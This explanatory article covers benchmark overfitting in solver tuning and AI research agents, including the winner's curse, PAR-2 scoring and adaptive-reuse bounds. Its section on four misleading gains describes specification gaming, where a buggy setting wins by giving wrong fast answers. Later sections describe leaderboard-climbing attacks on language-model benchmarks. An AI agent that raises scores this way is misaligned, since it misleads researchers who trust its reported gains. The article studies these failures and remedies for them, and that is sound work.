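# Benchmark overfitting in automated algorithm research, from solver tuning to AI agents

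## What are solvers, solver competitions and automated tuning, and what does overfitting mean here?

In automated algorithm research, a search procedure or, more recently, an AI agent changes a program, tests it on a fixed set of problems (a benchmark) and keeps the changes that improve the score. Benchmark overfitting occurs when part of the improvement is specific to those test problems, or to how the score is measured, and does not carry over to the problems people want solved. Researchers have run such searches for about two decades, mostly on programs for hard combinatorial problems such as scheduling, route planning and verifying computer chips. Much of that work is on one problem, Boolean satisfiability.

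### Boolean satisfiability and its solvers

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether the variables of a logical formula can take values, true or false, that make the whole formula true. A small example:

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

The signs ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each bracket is a clause, which is true if at least one of its entries is true. The formula is true only if all three clauses are true. Only two of the eight possible assignments satisfy it. One sets x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false, and the other sets x₂ to true and x₁ and x₃ to false. Adding the clauses (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) and (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) makes the formula unsatisfiable, which means that no assignment makes it true.

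A specific formula like this is an *instance*. A *solver* is a program that accepts any instance of a given problem type. A SAT solver either returns a satisfying assignment or reports that none exists.

Trying all the assignments works for three variables, but each further variable doubles their number. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey of the field, describes formulas from hardware and software checking with tens of thousands of variables. Solvers therefore combine guessing with deduction. In the example, suppose the solver sets x₁ to true. The second clause then requires x₃ to be true, the third requires x₂ to be false, and the search is over. On larger formulas a guess often leads to a contradiction. A modern solver traces the contradiction back to the choices that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and undoes some of its guesses. This method is called conflict-driven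 clause learning. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) works through a formula of eight clauses in which three guesses force one variable to be both true and false. The solver then adds a short clause that rules out the mistake.

A solver must decide which variable to guess next, when to abandon a search and restart it, and which of the added clauses to throw away. Deduction alone does not settle these choices, so solvers use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but carry no guarantee. The choices can greatly affect how long a search takes. If a bad early guess leaves 30 variables open, the solver may have to rule out up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, before it can take the guess back. Even a sensible-looking rule can backfire. Krüger and colleagues took clauses that Glucose, a leading solver, had derived itself and added random selections of them to the original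 formulas. They found that Glucose became much slower on a surprising number of instances.

As a result, running times vary enormously, even between realistic instances of the same size, and one instance can take dramatically different times with different solvers (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, 2012). Nobody has a good theory of why. A heuristic that works well for chip verification may work very badly for timetables, so no single solver is best for every problem.

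### Parameters, tuning and the score

Because no heuristic is best on every problem, developers leave many choices open as *parameters*, settings that a user can change without editing the code. Version 4 of Glucose has 41 of them, according to *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022). One sets the probability that the solver gives a variable a random value instead of following its heuristic. Another switches a preliminary simplification of the formula on or off. Lingeling, another SAT solver, has more than 300 parameters and about 10⁹⁴⁷ possible combinations of settings, according to *Algorithm Configuration*, a lecture for SAT researchers (Lindauer, 2016).

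*Algorithm configuration* is the automated search for the settings that make a solver perform best on a set of instances. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, write the task as

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} c(\theta, \pi)$$

where Θ is the set of all permitted settings, Π is the set of instances, and c(θ, π) is the cost, usually the running time, of the solver with settings θ on instance π. The gains can be very large. For the solver SPEAR on software-verification instances, Schede and colleagues cite a drop in mean running time from 787.1 to 1.5 seconds. The comparison was with settings that had already received a week of manual tuning, and Lindauer notes that it used instances the search had not touched.

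The sum in the formula covers the instances a researcher has, but the researcher cares about future ones. *Development instances* are those whose results guide the search or the choice of the final candidate. *Held-out instances* play no part in either. (The literature usually calls them training and test instances.) An instance that the search never used still counts as a development instance if someone consulted its result to pick the winner. Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2009), in *ParamILS*, the paper on an influential tuning program of that name, explain the reason for the separation. A score on the development instances is a biased estimate of the true cost because the same instances are used both to select the settings and to evaluate them. Yet Biere and Heule, in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, observe that evaluations of SAT solvers usually rely on existing benchmarks and rarely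 take measures against overfitting.

The score itself needs a convention for runs that never finish. Experimenters stop each run at a time limit, and then have to decide what an unsolved instance costs. *PAR-2*, short for penalized average running time with factor 2, is the rule of the SAT Competition, a yearly contest among solvers: average the running times, and count each unsolved instance as twice the time limit. For n instances and a limit of T seconds,

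$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if the solver finishes instance } i \text{ in } t_i \le T \text{ seconds} \\ 2T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lower PAR-2 score is better. For example, a solver with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance finishes four of five instances in 12, 340, 1,900 and 4,748 seconds and fails on the fifth, which counts as 10,000 seconds. Its PAR-2 is (12 + 340 + 1,900 + 4,748 + 10,000) / 5 = 3,400. If a new version runs twice as fast on the four solved instances but still fails on the fifth, the score falls to 2,700. If it is no faster on those four but finishes the fifth in 4,900 seconds, the score falls to 2,380. Instances near the time limit therefore have an outsized influence, and a small change in speed on them can look like a large advance.

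Tuning programs often use a penalty of ten times the limit instead, which gives PAR-10. Hoos, Hutter and Leyton-Brown (2021) report in *Automated Configuration and Selection of SAT Solvers* that tuning cut the solver ProbSAT's PAR-10 from 3,000 to 2 on one family of formulas. With a 300-second limit, these scores mean that ProbSAT solved none of the formulas before tuning and all of them afterwards, in two seconds on average.

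The SAT community has held such contests since 2002. Each main-track team must submit source code, a short description of its solver and 20 instances that no earlier competition used (SAT Competition, *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*). The organisers run all the solvers on the same instances and the same type of machine. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* specified 300 to 600 instances for the 2026 main track, with 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory for each. A solver must back every answer with a certificate, either the satisfying assignment or a proof of unsatisfiability that another program can check. A single wrong answer disqualifies the solver. The solver with the lowest PAR-2 score wins. The 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 instances, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that competed in other tracks.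 AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers now have their own sub-tracks and awards, and cannot win the regular prizes.

### The loop that tuners and AI agents share

Nearly every method of improving a solver against a benchmark, manual or automatic, has the same skeleton:

1. Propose a candidate, such as a new setting or a new piece of code.
2. Run it on the development instances.
3. Compute its score.
4. Keep it if it beats the best candidate so far.
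5. Repeat until time or money runs out.

People tuned solvers by hand long before they automated it. They changed one parameter, reran the benchmark, kept the change if the score improved, and stopped when no single change helped. Lindauer calls this "Graduate Student Descent". ParamILS automates the same procedure and adds random jumps, so the search does not get stuck at the first setting that no single change improves. It also saves computing time by cutting off a candidate's runs once it has lost the comparison.

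An *AI research agent* is a language model with tools that repeatedly edits code, runs experiments and uses the scores to choose its next edit. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built mostly at the chip company NVIDIA that uses such agents to improve SAT solvers. It started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one language model planned changes and a second rewrote the solver's code. Automatic checks tested the new version for crashes and wrong answers. If it passed, a cluster of 800 processor nodes ran it on the 400 instances of the 2024 competition, and the models received the PAR-2 results for the next cycle. The published run took 70 cycles, during which the checks caught 11 versions that crashed on some instances and four that failed validation of their answers or proofs.

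A parameter tuner chooses among options that a developer wrote down in advance, while SATLUTION could change almost anything in the program. Both can overfit because they choose what to keep based on the development score.

Two quantities describe overfitting. The *generalization gap* is the difference between a candidate's score on development data and its score on held-out data. *Overtuning* means continuing to improve the development score until the chosen candidate is worse on held-out data than an earlier choice. Suppose a search chooses three candidates in turn, with development scores of 3,400, 3,000 and 2,900 seconds and held-out scores of 3,500, 3,200 and 3,300 seconds, where lower is better. The second candidate has a gap of 200 seconds but no overtuning, because it beats the first on held-out data. The third has a gap of 400 seconds and is 100 seconds worse than the second on held-out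 data, so the search has overtuned by 100 seconds.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer formalised this distinction for tuning machine-learning models in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). They argue that overtuning is the real concern, because a gap is expected with finite data and does no harm if the candidates are still ranked correctly. In roughly 10% of the searches they reanalysed, overtuning led to a final choice worse than the default or the first setting tried.

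### Four ways a measured gain can mislead

Overfitting in this narrow sense is only part of the problem. Suppose a solver called Finch, with its default settings, has a PAR-2 of 2,000 seconds on 400 hardware-verification instances. A tuner tries 500 settings and returns one that scores 1,800. The 200-second gain may be real, or it may be *illusory progress*, a gain that disappears on fresh instances, against a well-tuned baseline, or once the measurement is fixed. Four different faults could produce an illusory gain, alone or in combination, and testing on fresh hardware-verification instances would reliably expose only selection noise.

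**Selection noise** can explain the gain even if none of the 500 settings is better than the default. Their scores still vary, because the 400 instances are only a sample and because many solvers make random choices, so two runs on the same instance take different times. With a 5,000-second limit, 16 instances that finish just inside the limit instead of just outside are enough to produce the whole gain. The tuner keeps the setting with the luckiest score, and on new instances Finch's score returns to about 2,000. Single runs can mislead even when comparing the best solvers. *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction* compares results from the 2014 SAT Competition with 100 repeated runs and shows that, on one industrial instance, the solver that had been faster than Lingeling in the competition was more likely to be the slower of the two. The remedy is to use more instances and repeated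 runs during the search, then measure the chosen setting on held-out instances from the same source.

**Distribution shift.** Perhaps Finch really is faster at hardware verification and scores about 1,800 on any new batch of such instances. A railway company then uses it for timetables, where the new settings score 2,400, worse than the old settings' 2,000. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference in kind, size or origin between the instances used in development and those met later. Eggensperger and colleagues show how much a close match between the two matters. When they tuned the solver clasp on one family of puzzle-like instances, the settings ranked almost identically on development and held-out instances, with a correlation of 0.99. They also reconstructed an experiment that had tuned Lingeling on the easier part of a mixed industrial collection and tested it on the hard remainder.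 There the correlation was 0.15, and the improvements did not carry over. Collecting more hardware-verification instances would not help the railway company. Someone has to test Finch on timetables or claim the gain for hardware verification only.

**A weak baseline.** Suppose Finch's developers present the tuned version as a better algorithm than a rival, Wren, which scores 1,900 with its default settings. Tuned Finch also beats Wren on held-out instances, but Wren would score 1,750 if it too were tuned with 500 trials. Hutter and colleagues note in *ParamILS* that one algorithm may beat another because it is "fundamentally superior" or because its developers set its parameters better. Tuning can change a ranking considerably. Hoos and colleagues report that in one track of a 2013 contest, where the organisers tuned every entrant automatically, the solvers that finished first, second and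 third would have come sixth, fourth and fifth with their default settings. The remedy is to put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the new algorithm.

**Specification gaming.** Finally, one of the 500 settings might trigger a bug that makes Finch declare some hard formulas unsatisfiable within seconds, although they have solutions. If the scoring program records the time without checking the answer, the score improves. *Specification gaming* means raising the score in a way that satisfies the scoring rule but not its purpose, and it can happen without anyone intending it. In 2012 Eggensperger and colleagues tuned Glucose and quickly found settings that seemed to set a new record on industrial instances, but the settings had activated a bug of this kind. Held-out instances don't protect against this, because the bug is just as fast on them. It helps if the scoring program checks each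 answer independently and gives wrong ones the worst possible score.

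## How can choosing the best of many candidates produce gains that are not real?

A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose measurement error was in its favour. The winner's score is therefore too good on average, even if each candidate's score is unbiased. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

### The size of the effect

Take N candidates that are all equally good and run each on n instances. Let s be the spread (the standard deviation) of the error on one instance. If the instances are independent, the error of the average has the smaller spread σ = s/√n, the standard error. Write εᵢ for the number of seconds by which candidate i's score flatters it. The winner is the candidate with the largest εᵢ. If the errors are roughly normal, then for any positive number t

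$$\exp\left(t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]\right) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(t \max_i \varepsilon_i)\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(t\,\varepsilon_i)\right] = N \exp\left(t^2\sigma^2/2\right)$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of N positive numbers is no larger than their sum. The last step is a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper limit of (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ. The result is

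$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N} = s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

In an invented case, the developers of the solver Finch, from earlier, write 70 variants, all with the same true PAR-2 score as the original, 2,000 seconds. They run each variant on 400 instances. The spread per instance is 1,500 seconds and the errors are independent, so each score has a standard error of 1,500/√400 = 75 seconds. Any one variant has only about a 9% chance of looking at least 100 seconds better than it is, but at least one of the 70 almost certainly will. On average, the best of them looks about 180 seconds better, with a score near 1,820, which is within the bound of 219 seconds on the expected gain. When the developers run the winner on 400 fresh instances, its expected score is 2,000 seconds, the same as the original's, with a standard error of 75 seconds.

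The bound is loose when there are few candidates. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) give the exact average for four candidates as 1.03 standard errors, while the bound is 1.67. For 70 candidates, the average is about 2.4 and the bound is about 2.9.

Testing more candidates inflates the winner's score only slowly. Going from 70 candidates to 4,900 raises the bound on this inflation from 219 to 309 seconds. Adding test instances reduces the inflation faster, since four times as many instances halve it. But real improvements in a mature solver may also be small, and an error of 100 seconds can easily exceed them.

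### What determines the spread

Running times range from under a second to the time limit, so the raw spread over a benchmark can be thousands of seconds. Much of this spread does not affect which candidate wins, because a formula that is hard for one variant of Finch is usually hard for the others. When all the candidates run on the same instances, an unlucky batch makes all their scores worse together. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates matters. If the errors of the 70 variants had a correlation of 0.75, that part would be half as large, and the winner would look 90 seconds better instead of 180. The bound derived above still holds, because the derivation did not use independence, but the true effect lies further below it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about machine-learning models, which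 often make the same mistakes.

A solver's random choices are determined by a number called the seed. If every run uses a new seed, the resulting noise differs between candidates and does not cancel when we compare them. Repeating each run five times and averaging the results cuts the variance from seeds to a fifth. It does not reduce the variance that comes from having only 400 instances, some of which happen to suit one variant.

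Solver running times are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most runs are short but a few are extremely long. Suppose Finch solves an instance in 10 seconds nine times out of ten and otherwise fails to solve it within 5,000 seconds. The instance's average PAR-2 contribution is about 1,000 seconds, with a spread of about 3,000. Someone who runs it three times will most likely see 10 seconds each time and conclude that there is almost no noise. Without a time limit the problem would be worse, because one very long run could outweigh hundreds of others. For some distributions the spread would even be infinite, and the √n rule would fail. With PAR-2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds, each instance contributes between 0 and 10,000 seconds, so s cannot exceed 5,000.

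The time limit also adds noise. Suppose that on 40 of the 400 instances, Finch has an even chance of finishing in about 4,900 seconds or timing out. Each of these adds either 4,900 or 10,000 seconds to the total, although the underlying running times may differ by only a few minutes. Even if the other 360 instances took the same time on every run, these 40 would produce a standard error of about 40 seconds in the mean score. Under PAR-10, where a timeout counts as 50,000 seconds, it would be more than 350 seconds.

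### When some candidates really are better

In a real search the candidates are not equally good, and part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let τ be the spread of their true scores. If true scores and errors are both roughly normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a selected herd's advantage its offspring will inherit. With 70 candidates and σ = 75 seconds, a true spread of 75 seconds gives the winner an apparent lead of about 250 seconds, half of which is real. If the true spread is 25 seconds, the apparent lead is still almost 190 seconds, but only 19 are real. In both cases the top scorer is still the best choice among the candidates, but it may be worse than the version it replaces if most candidates are bad.

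Hu and Tang measured this in loops where small language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They measured the true effect on another 600 questions that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. When most candidates are harmful, more of those that pass do so by luck. A rewrite that is truly worse by one standard error can pass only if measurement error in its favor is larger than the harm, and those that pass look, on average, about 1.5 standard errors better than they are.

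Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses for their main experiment in advance, then ran the loop eight times in each of four settings. With 16 questions to select on, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256. This fits the √n rule, under which sixteen times as many questions should cut the error to a quarter. In one setting, sorting customer messages to a bank, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while the true accuracy ended slightly below its starting point. The larger question set raised the true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model on a question-sorting task, but made no clear difference on school mathematics.

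When the starting point is already good, most of a reported gain can be illusory. Hu and Tang also restarted GEPA, a published program that improves a language model's instructions, from the best result it had found. When GEPA used 16 questions to select among candidates, its own scores rose by another 25 points on each of two tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Reusing the same questions also changes how the errors add up. When a version wins by luck, the next candidate has to beat its inflated score. The errors therefore add up more slowly than they would with fresh questions, but a real improvement may fail to replace a lucky winner. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, and their data are consistent with it. With 16 questions, the measured gains of versions that replaced an earlier winner were too high by 5.2 points on average, while their model predicts 9.7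 for fresh questions. The experiment did not isolate the cause, and in the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final result was no better.

### From an inflated score to a worse choice

Schneider and colleagues' definitions make it possible to tell an inflated score from a worse choice. Let λₜ* be the setting with the best development score after t trials, dev its development score, and test its true score on new data from the same source. With lower scores better, they define

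$$\text{meta-overfitting}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \text{dev}(\lambda_t^*)$$

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}$$

They call the generalization gap meta-overfitting. Relative overtuning is the overtuning divided by the largest true improvement the search has reached. A value of 0.5 means half of that improvement is lost, and a value above 1 means the current setting is worse than the first one.

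Here is an invented search in which four settings take the lead in turn. The scores are PAR-2 in seconds.

| Step | Development score | True score | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,020 | 20 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 1,900 | 1,940 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,850 | 2,040 | 190 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 1,960 | 160 | 20 | 0.25 |

At step 3 the search has lost its entire 80-second improvement and another 20 seconds. Step 4 recovers most of that loss, so stopping at step 3 for fear of overfitting would have given a worse result than continuing.

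Schneider and colleagues computed these quantities for seven published collections of tuning runs for machine-learning models. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. Roughly 10% had a value above 1, which means the run ended worse than it began. Schneider and colleagues call this severe overtuning.

These percentages exclude runs in which the search barely improved on its first setting, because the denominator is then close to zero and the ratio becomes meaningless. Schneider and colleagues left out every run whose best true improvement was below 0.001 on scales such as accuracy, where 1 is perfect. That removed about 38.5% of the runs. The severe cases among the remaining runs make up about 6% of all runs. The excluded runs could add to that figure, since they include any run in which the first setting was the best and the search replaced it with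 a worse one. But the test scores are noisy, and on average this noise raises measured overtuning, because the formula compares the current choice with the lowest of several noisy scores.

Overtuning varied widely between the pooled collections. One showed almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs showed some overtuning, and more than 15% showed severe overtuning. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. With 5,000 data points instead of 500, the odds of overtuning fell by almost half. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, cut them by almost 40%. Longer searches raised the odds, but with diminishing effect, as expected if the winner's luck grows only with √(ln N). The type of model mattered more than any of these. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a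 flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Researchers had documented over-tuning in solver tuning well before these definitions existed.

### Why adaptive search is harder to bound

For a list of candidates that someone wrote down before seeing any scores, a guarantee is easy to derive. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. Adding up the chances of failure for k candidates gives

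$$\Pr\left[\text{some candidate's error exceeds } \varepsilon\right] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 50 classifiers and 5,000 test samples, all 50 measured accuracies are within 2.8 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

A tuner or an AI agent uses the scores so far to decide what to try next, rather than working from such a list. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a contest team changes its model because of a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data and the usual guarantee no longer applies. Even if the team submits only 50 models, different test data would have given different scores and led it to submit different models, so a valid bound has to cover every model it might have submitted. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the number of these possible models can grow exponentially.

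In the example, accuracy on 5,000 samples can take 5,001 different values. The team has seen 49 scores by the time it submits its fiftieth model, so there are up to 5,001⁴⁹ possible histories, each of which could lead to a different model. Replacing k with that number widens the margin from 2.8 points to about 21. Dwork and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of how much data is needed when every answer is a plain average on the same data. If the questions are fixed in advance, the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question can depend on earlier answers, it grows in direct proportion to that number in the worst case.

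*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof by describing an attack that climbs a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The contestant has to guess n hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and submits k lists of random guesses. About half of them score above 50% by luck. The contestant discards the others and combines the lucky lists by majority vote on each label, which adds up their small advantages over chance. With 4,000 labels and 400 random lists, the best single list scores a little over 52% on average, but the vote scores about 57%. On labels that the leaderboard does not use, the vote scores 50%. The false gain from picking the best list grows with √(ln k / n), whereas the gain from combining lists grows much faster, with √(k / n).

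### Bounding the search by limiting what it learns

The attack works because the leaderboard reveals a precise score for every submission. If the search learns less about the development data, it has fewer possible histories, and the bound shrinks. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this idea in a form that they credit to earlier work by Dwork's group. Suppose the final candidate depends on the development data only through one of M possible descriptions, and someone fixed the set of descriptions in advance. Then at most M different candidates can come out of the search, however it works inside. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true error rates of all of them differ by at most

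$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A description of b bits allows M = 2ᵇ possibilities, so the margin grows roughly with √(b/n). A result that fits in a few bits cannot contain much detail about 5,000 particular samples.

Blum and Hardt's remedy for leaderboards, the *ladder*, limits the information that contestants receive. It announces a new score, rounded, only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Contestants therefore learn nothing from submissions that fail to improve clearly, and the attack relied mostly on such submissions. With a suitable margin, the error of the announced best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. A second version automatically sets the margin to about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When Blum and Hardt applied this version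 to 1,785 submissions from a real contest, the ranking hardly changed.

Bertran and colleagues reduce the feedback further, to a single bit per query: yes if the new model beats the best so far, no if it doesn't. In their example there are 5,000 validation samples, at most 50 queries, and the search stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the time of the seventh, the only thing the search has learned is which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining six. The number of possible histories is

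$$\binom{49}{6} = 13{,}983{,}816$$

To cover all seven improvements at once with 95% confidence, they divide the permitted 5% chance of failure equally, so δ = 0.05/7 for each. For the first model M is 1, and for the seventh it is about 14 million:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \cdot 1 \cdot 140)}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.024 \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \cdot 13{,}983{,}816 \cdot 140)}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.047$$

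The measured accuracy is therefore within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh. The same counting argument gave a margin of about 21 points with full scores. If the seventh model scores more than 7.1 points above the first, the two intervals do not overlap and some of the progress must be real. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, AI research agents did about as well with this limited feedback as with full scores.

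The guarantee is much less useful for solvers. It assumes only that scores lie in a fixed range, and for PAR-2 with a 5,000-second limit that range is 10,000 seconds wide. With 400 instances and a fixed list of 70 candidates, the margin is about 1,000 seconds, more than four times the 219-second bound in the Finch example. Finch's developers could not use the guarantee to certify a gain of 200 seconds. They would have to estimate the actual spread or run the winner on fresh instances.

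### How far ordinary practice is from the worst case

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years without the damage that is possible in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check the public ranking throughout, but the final ranking came from a separate test set that the organisers used only once. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a test set only to see whether their latest attempt is well above the previous best are in effect following the ladder rule, even if nobody imposes it.

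That explanation works less well when a benchmark reports many scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) consider tests with several criteria, which users may weight differently. For example, three models might have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. Each is the best under some weighting, so each can count as a new record and reveal something about the test data. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set still needs to grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of ln k, the test set must grow with √k.

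Allouah and Duchi also adapted the majority-vote attack to four real benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for dividing the questions between two existing models, then combined the promising ones. When the benchmark reported only new records in the overall average, the attacker finished first on the reused half of the data but not on the held-out half in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the benchmark reported the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attack was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. However, a solver benchmark that reports a separate result for each family of formulas gives this more detailed kind of feedback.

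All of these bounds also assume that the development instances are drawn independently and from the same source as future instances. Instances in solver benchmarks are often not fully independent, because they come in families of near-copies. If Finch's 400 instances were 20 families of 20 almost identical formulas, they would carry little more information than 20 independent instances, and the standard error could be as high as 335 seconds instead of 75. Under a distribution shift, future instances no longer come from the same source, so a margin calculated for hardware verification does not apply to the railway company's timetables, however small it is.

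## How well did automatically tuned solvers do on instances they were not tuned on?

Automatically tuned solvers mostly did well on new instances, as long as those came from the same family as the development instances. Researchers have tested tuned solvers on held-out instances since at least 2007. Some speedups of several hundred times held on unseen instances, but a few tuned settings did worse than the defaults they replaced.

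### How ParamILS searches

ParamILS starts from a solver's default setting and looks for better ones by changing a few parameters at a time. As Hutter and colleagues describe it, the search goes like this:

1. Compare the default with ten random settings and start from the best.
2. Change one parameter at a time, in random order, and move to the first changed setting that wins its comparison. Continue until no single change wins.
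3. Make three random changes and repeat step 2 from there.
4. Keep the result if it is at least as good as the setting before the random changes, and otherwise go back. About once in a hundred rounds, jump to a completely random setting.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out, then return the best setting found.

The tuning result depends heavily on how the program compares settings. The simple version, BasicILS(N), runs two settings on the same N development instances with the same random seeds and compares their averages. A small N makes the search fast but the comparisons unreliable, while a large N adds hours of measuring bad settings more precisely than necessary.

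FocusedILS, the version most people use, increases the number of runs as it searches. Suppose the current setting of the invented solver Finch has 40 runs behind it. The program first runs a new setting on one instance and drops it if it is slower. If it is faster, the program adds a second instance, compares the averages over both, and so on. The new setting replaces the current one only if it reaches all 40 instances and its average is at least as good. It then receives bonus runs, more of them the longer the search has gone without an improvement, so a setting that won by luck has to stay ahead on more and more instances.

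Hutter and colleagues prove that FocusedILS eventually finds the best setting if it has unlimited time and instances. They point out that with a finite development set, it can only find the best setting for that set.

Later tuners changed mainly how the next candidate is chosen. Hoos and colleagues describe three of them:

- **SMAC** trains a statistical model on the runs so far, uses it to predict which untested settings will be fast, and tries those along with some random ones.
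- **irace** races a group of settings over one instance after another and drops those that are statistically worse. It then draws new settings close to the parameter values that did well.
- **GGA** is a genetic algorithm. It combines pairs of good settings into new ones and raises the number of instances per comparison from generation to generation.

All three still select on the development instances, so the winner's curse applies to them too.

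### Over-confidence and over-tuning

*Automatic Algorithm Configuration based on Local Search* (Hutter, Hoos and Stützle, 2007) distinguished two problems with tuning on a fixed set of runs. *Over-confidence*, also called the generalization gap, means that the selected configuration scores better on the development runs than on new ones. *Over-tuning*, a term from Birattari's 2004 thesis, means that further tuning makes the held-out score worse. Birattari had shown only a very small effect, using a billion simulated runs.

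Their calculation for over-confidence gives a much larger error than the bounds for normally distributed scores. Running times often follow something close to an exponential distribution, in which short runs are common and long ones increasingly rare. Suppose n settings all have the same true mean μ, and each gets a single run. The chance that the shortest of these runs takes longer than t is

$$\Pr[\min_i T_i > t] = \left(e^{-t/\mu}\right)^n = e^{-nt/\mu}$$

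which is again an exponential distribution, with mean μ/n. If 200 settings of Finch all average 1,000 seconds, the best of them will look as if it takes five. With 100 runs per setting instead of one, the best would look like about 750 seconds.

To see whether this happens in practice, Hutter and colleagues tuned SAPS, a SAT solver that starts from a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time. They used a single instance, which was to complete a partly filled Latin square, and measured performance in search steps instead of seconds. They first tuned with BasicILS(1), which scores each setting from one run. At each point in the tuning, they ran the current best setting 1,000 more times to find its true score, and they repeated the whole experiment 100 times. The development and held-out curves diverged, and in the unluckier repetitions the held-out score got worse as tuning went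 on. FocusedILS avoided this problem, and its two curves were almost identical after ten seconds of tuning.

With 100 runs per setting, over-confidence remained but did little harm. BasicILS(100) cut the number of steps SAPS needed from 85,500 to 8,700 on the development runs and 10,900 on new ones. The development result was a fifth lower than the result on new runs, but the tuned solver was still almost eight times as fast as the default.

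The 2009 experiments by Hutter and colleagues allow the same comparison across instances. They covered five combinations of solver and instance family, each with 1,000 development and 1,000 held-out instances. Each BasicILS(100) search used 100 of the development instances. The table gives PAR-10 in seconds with a five-second limit, averaged over 25 searches.

| Solver and instance family | Development, default → tuned | Held-out, default → tuned | Improvement factor, development | Improvement factor, held-out |
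|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS, graph colouring | 19.93 → 0.38 | 20.41 → 0.59 | 52 | 35 |
| SPEAR, graph colouring | 10.61 → 6.78 | 9.74 → 8.13 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| SAPS, Latin squares | 12.71 → 3.19 | 12.97 → 4.87 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| SPEAR, Latin squares | 2.77 → 0.36 | 2.65 → 1.32 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| CPLEX, auctions | 1.61 → 0.72 | 1.61 → 0.72 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Tuning improved SPEAR nearly eightfold on the Latin square instances used for development, but only twofold on held-out instances. In the auction family, where the instances are all nearly the same size, the improvement did not shrink. In all five cases, the tuned solver beat the default on held-out instances.

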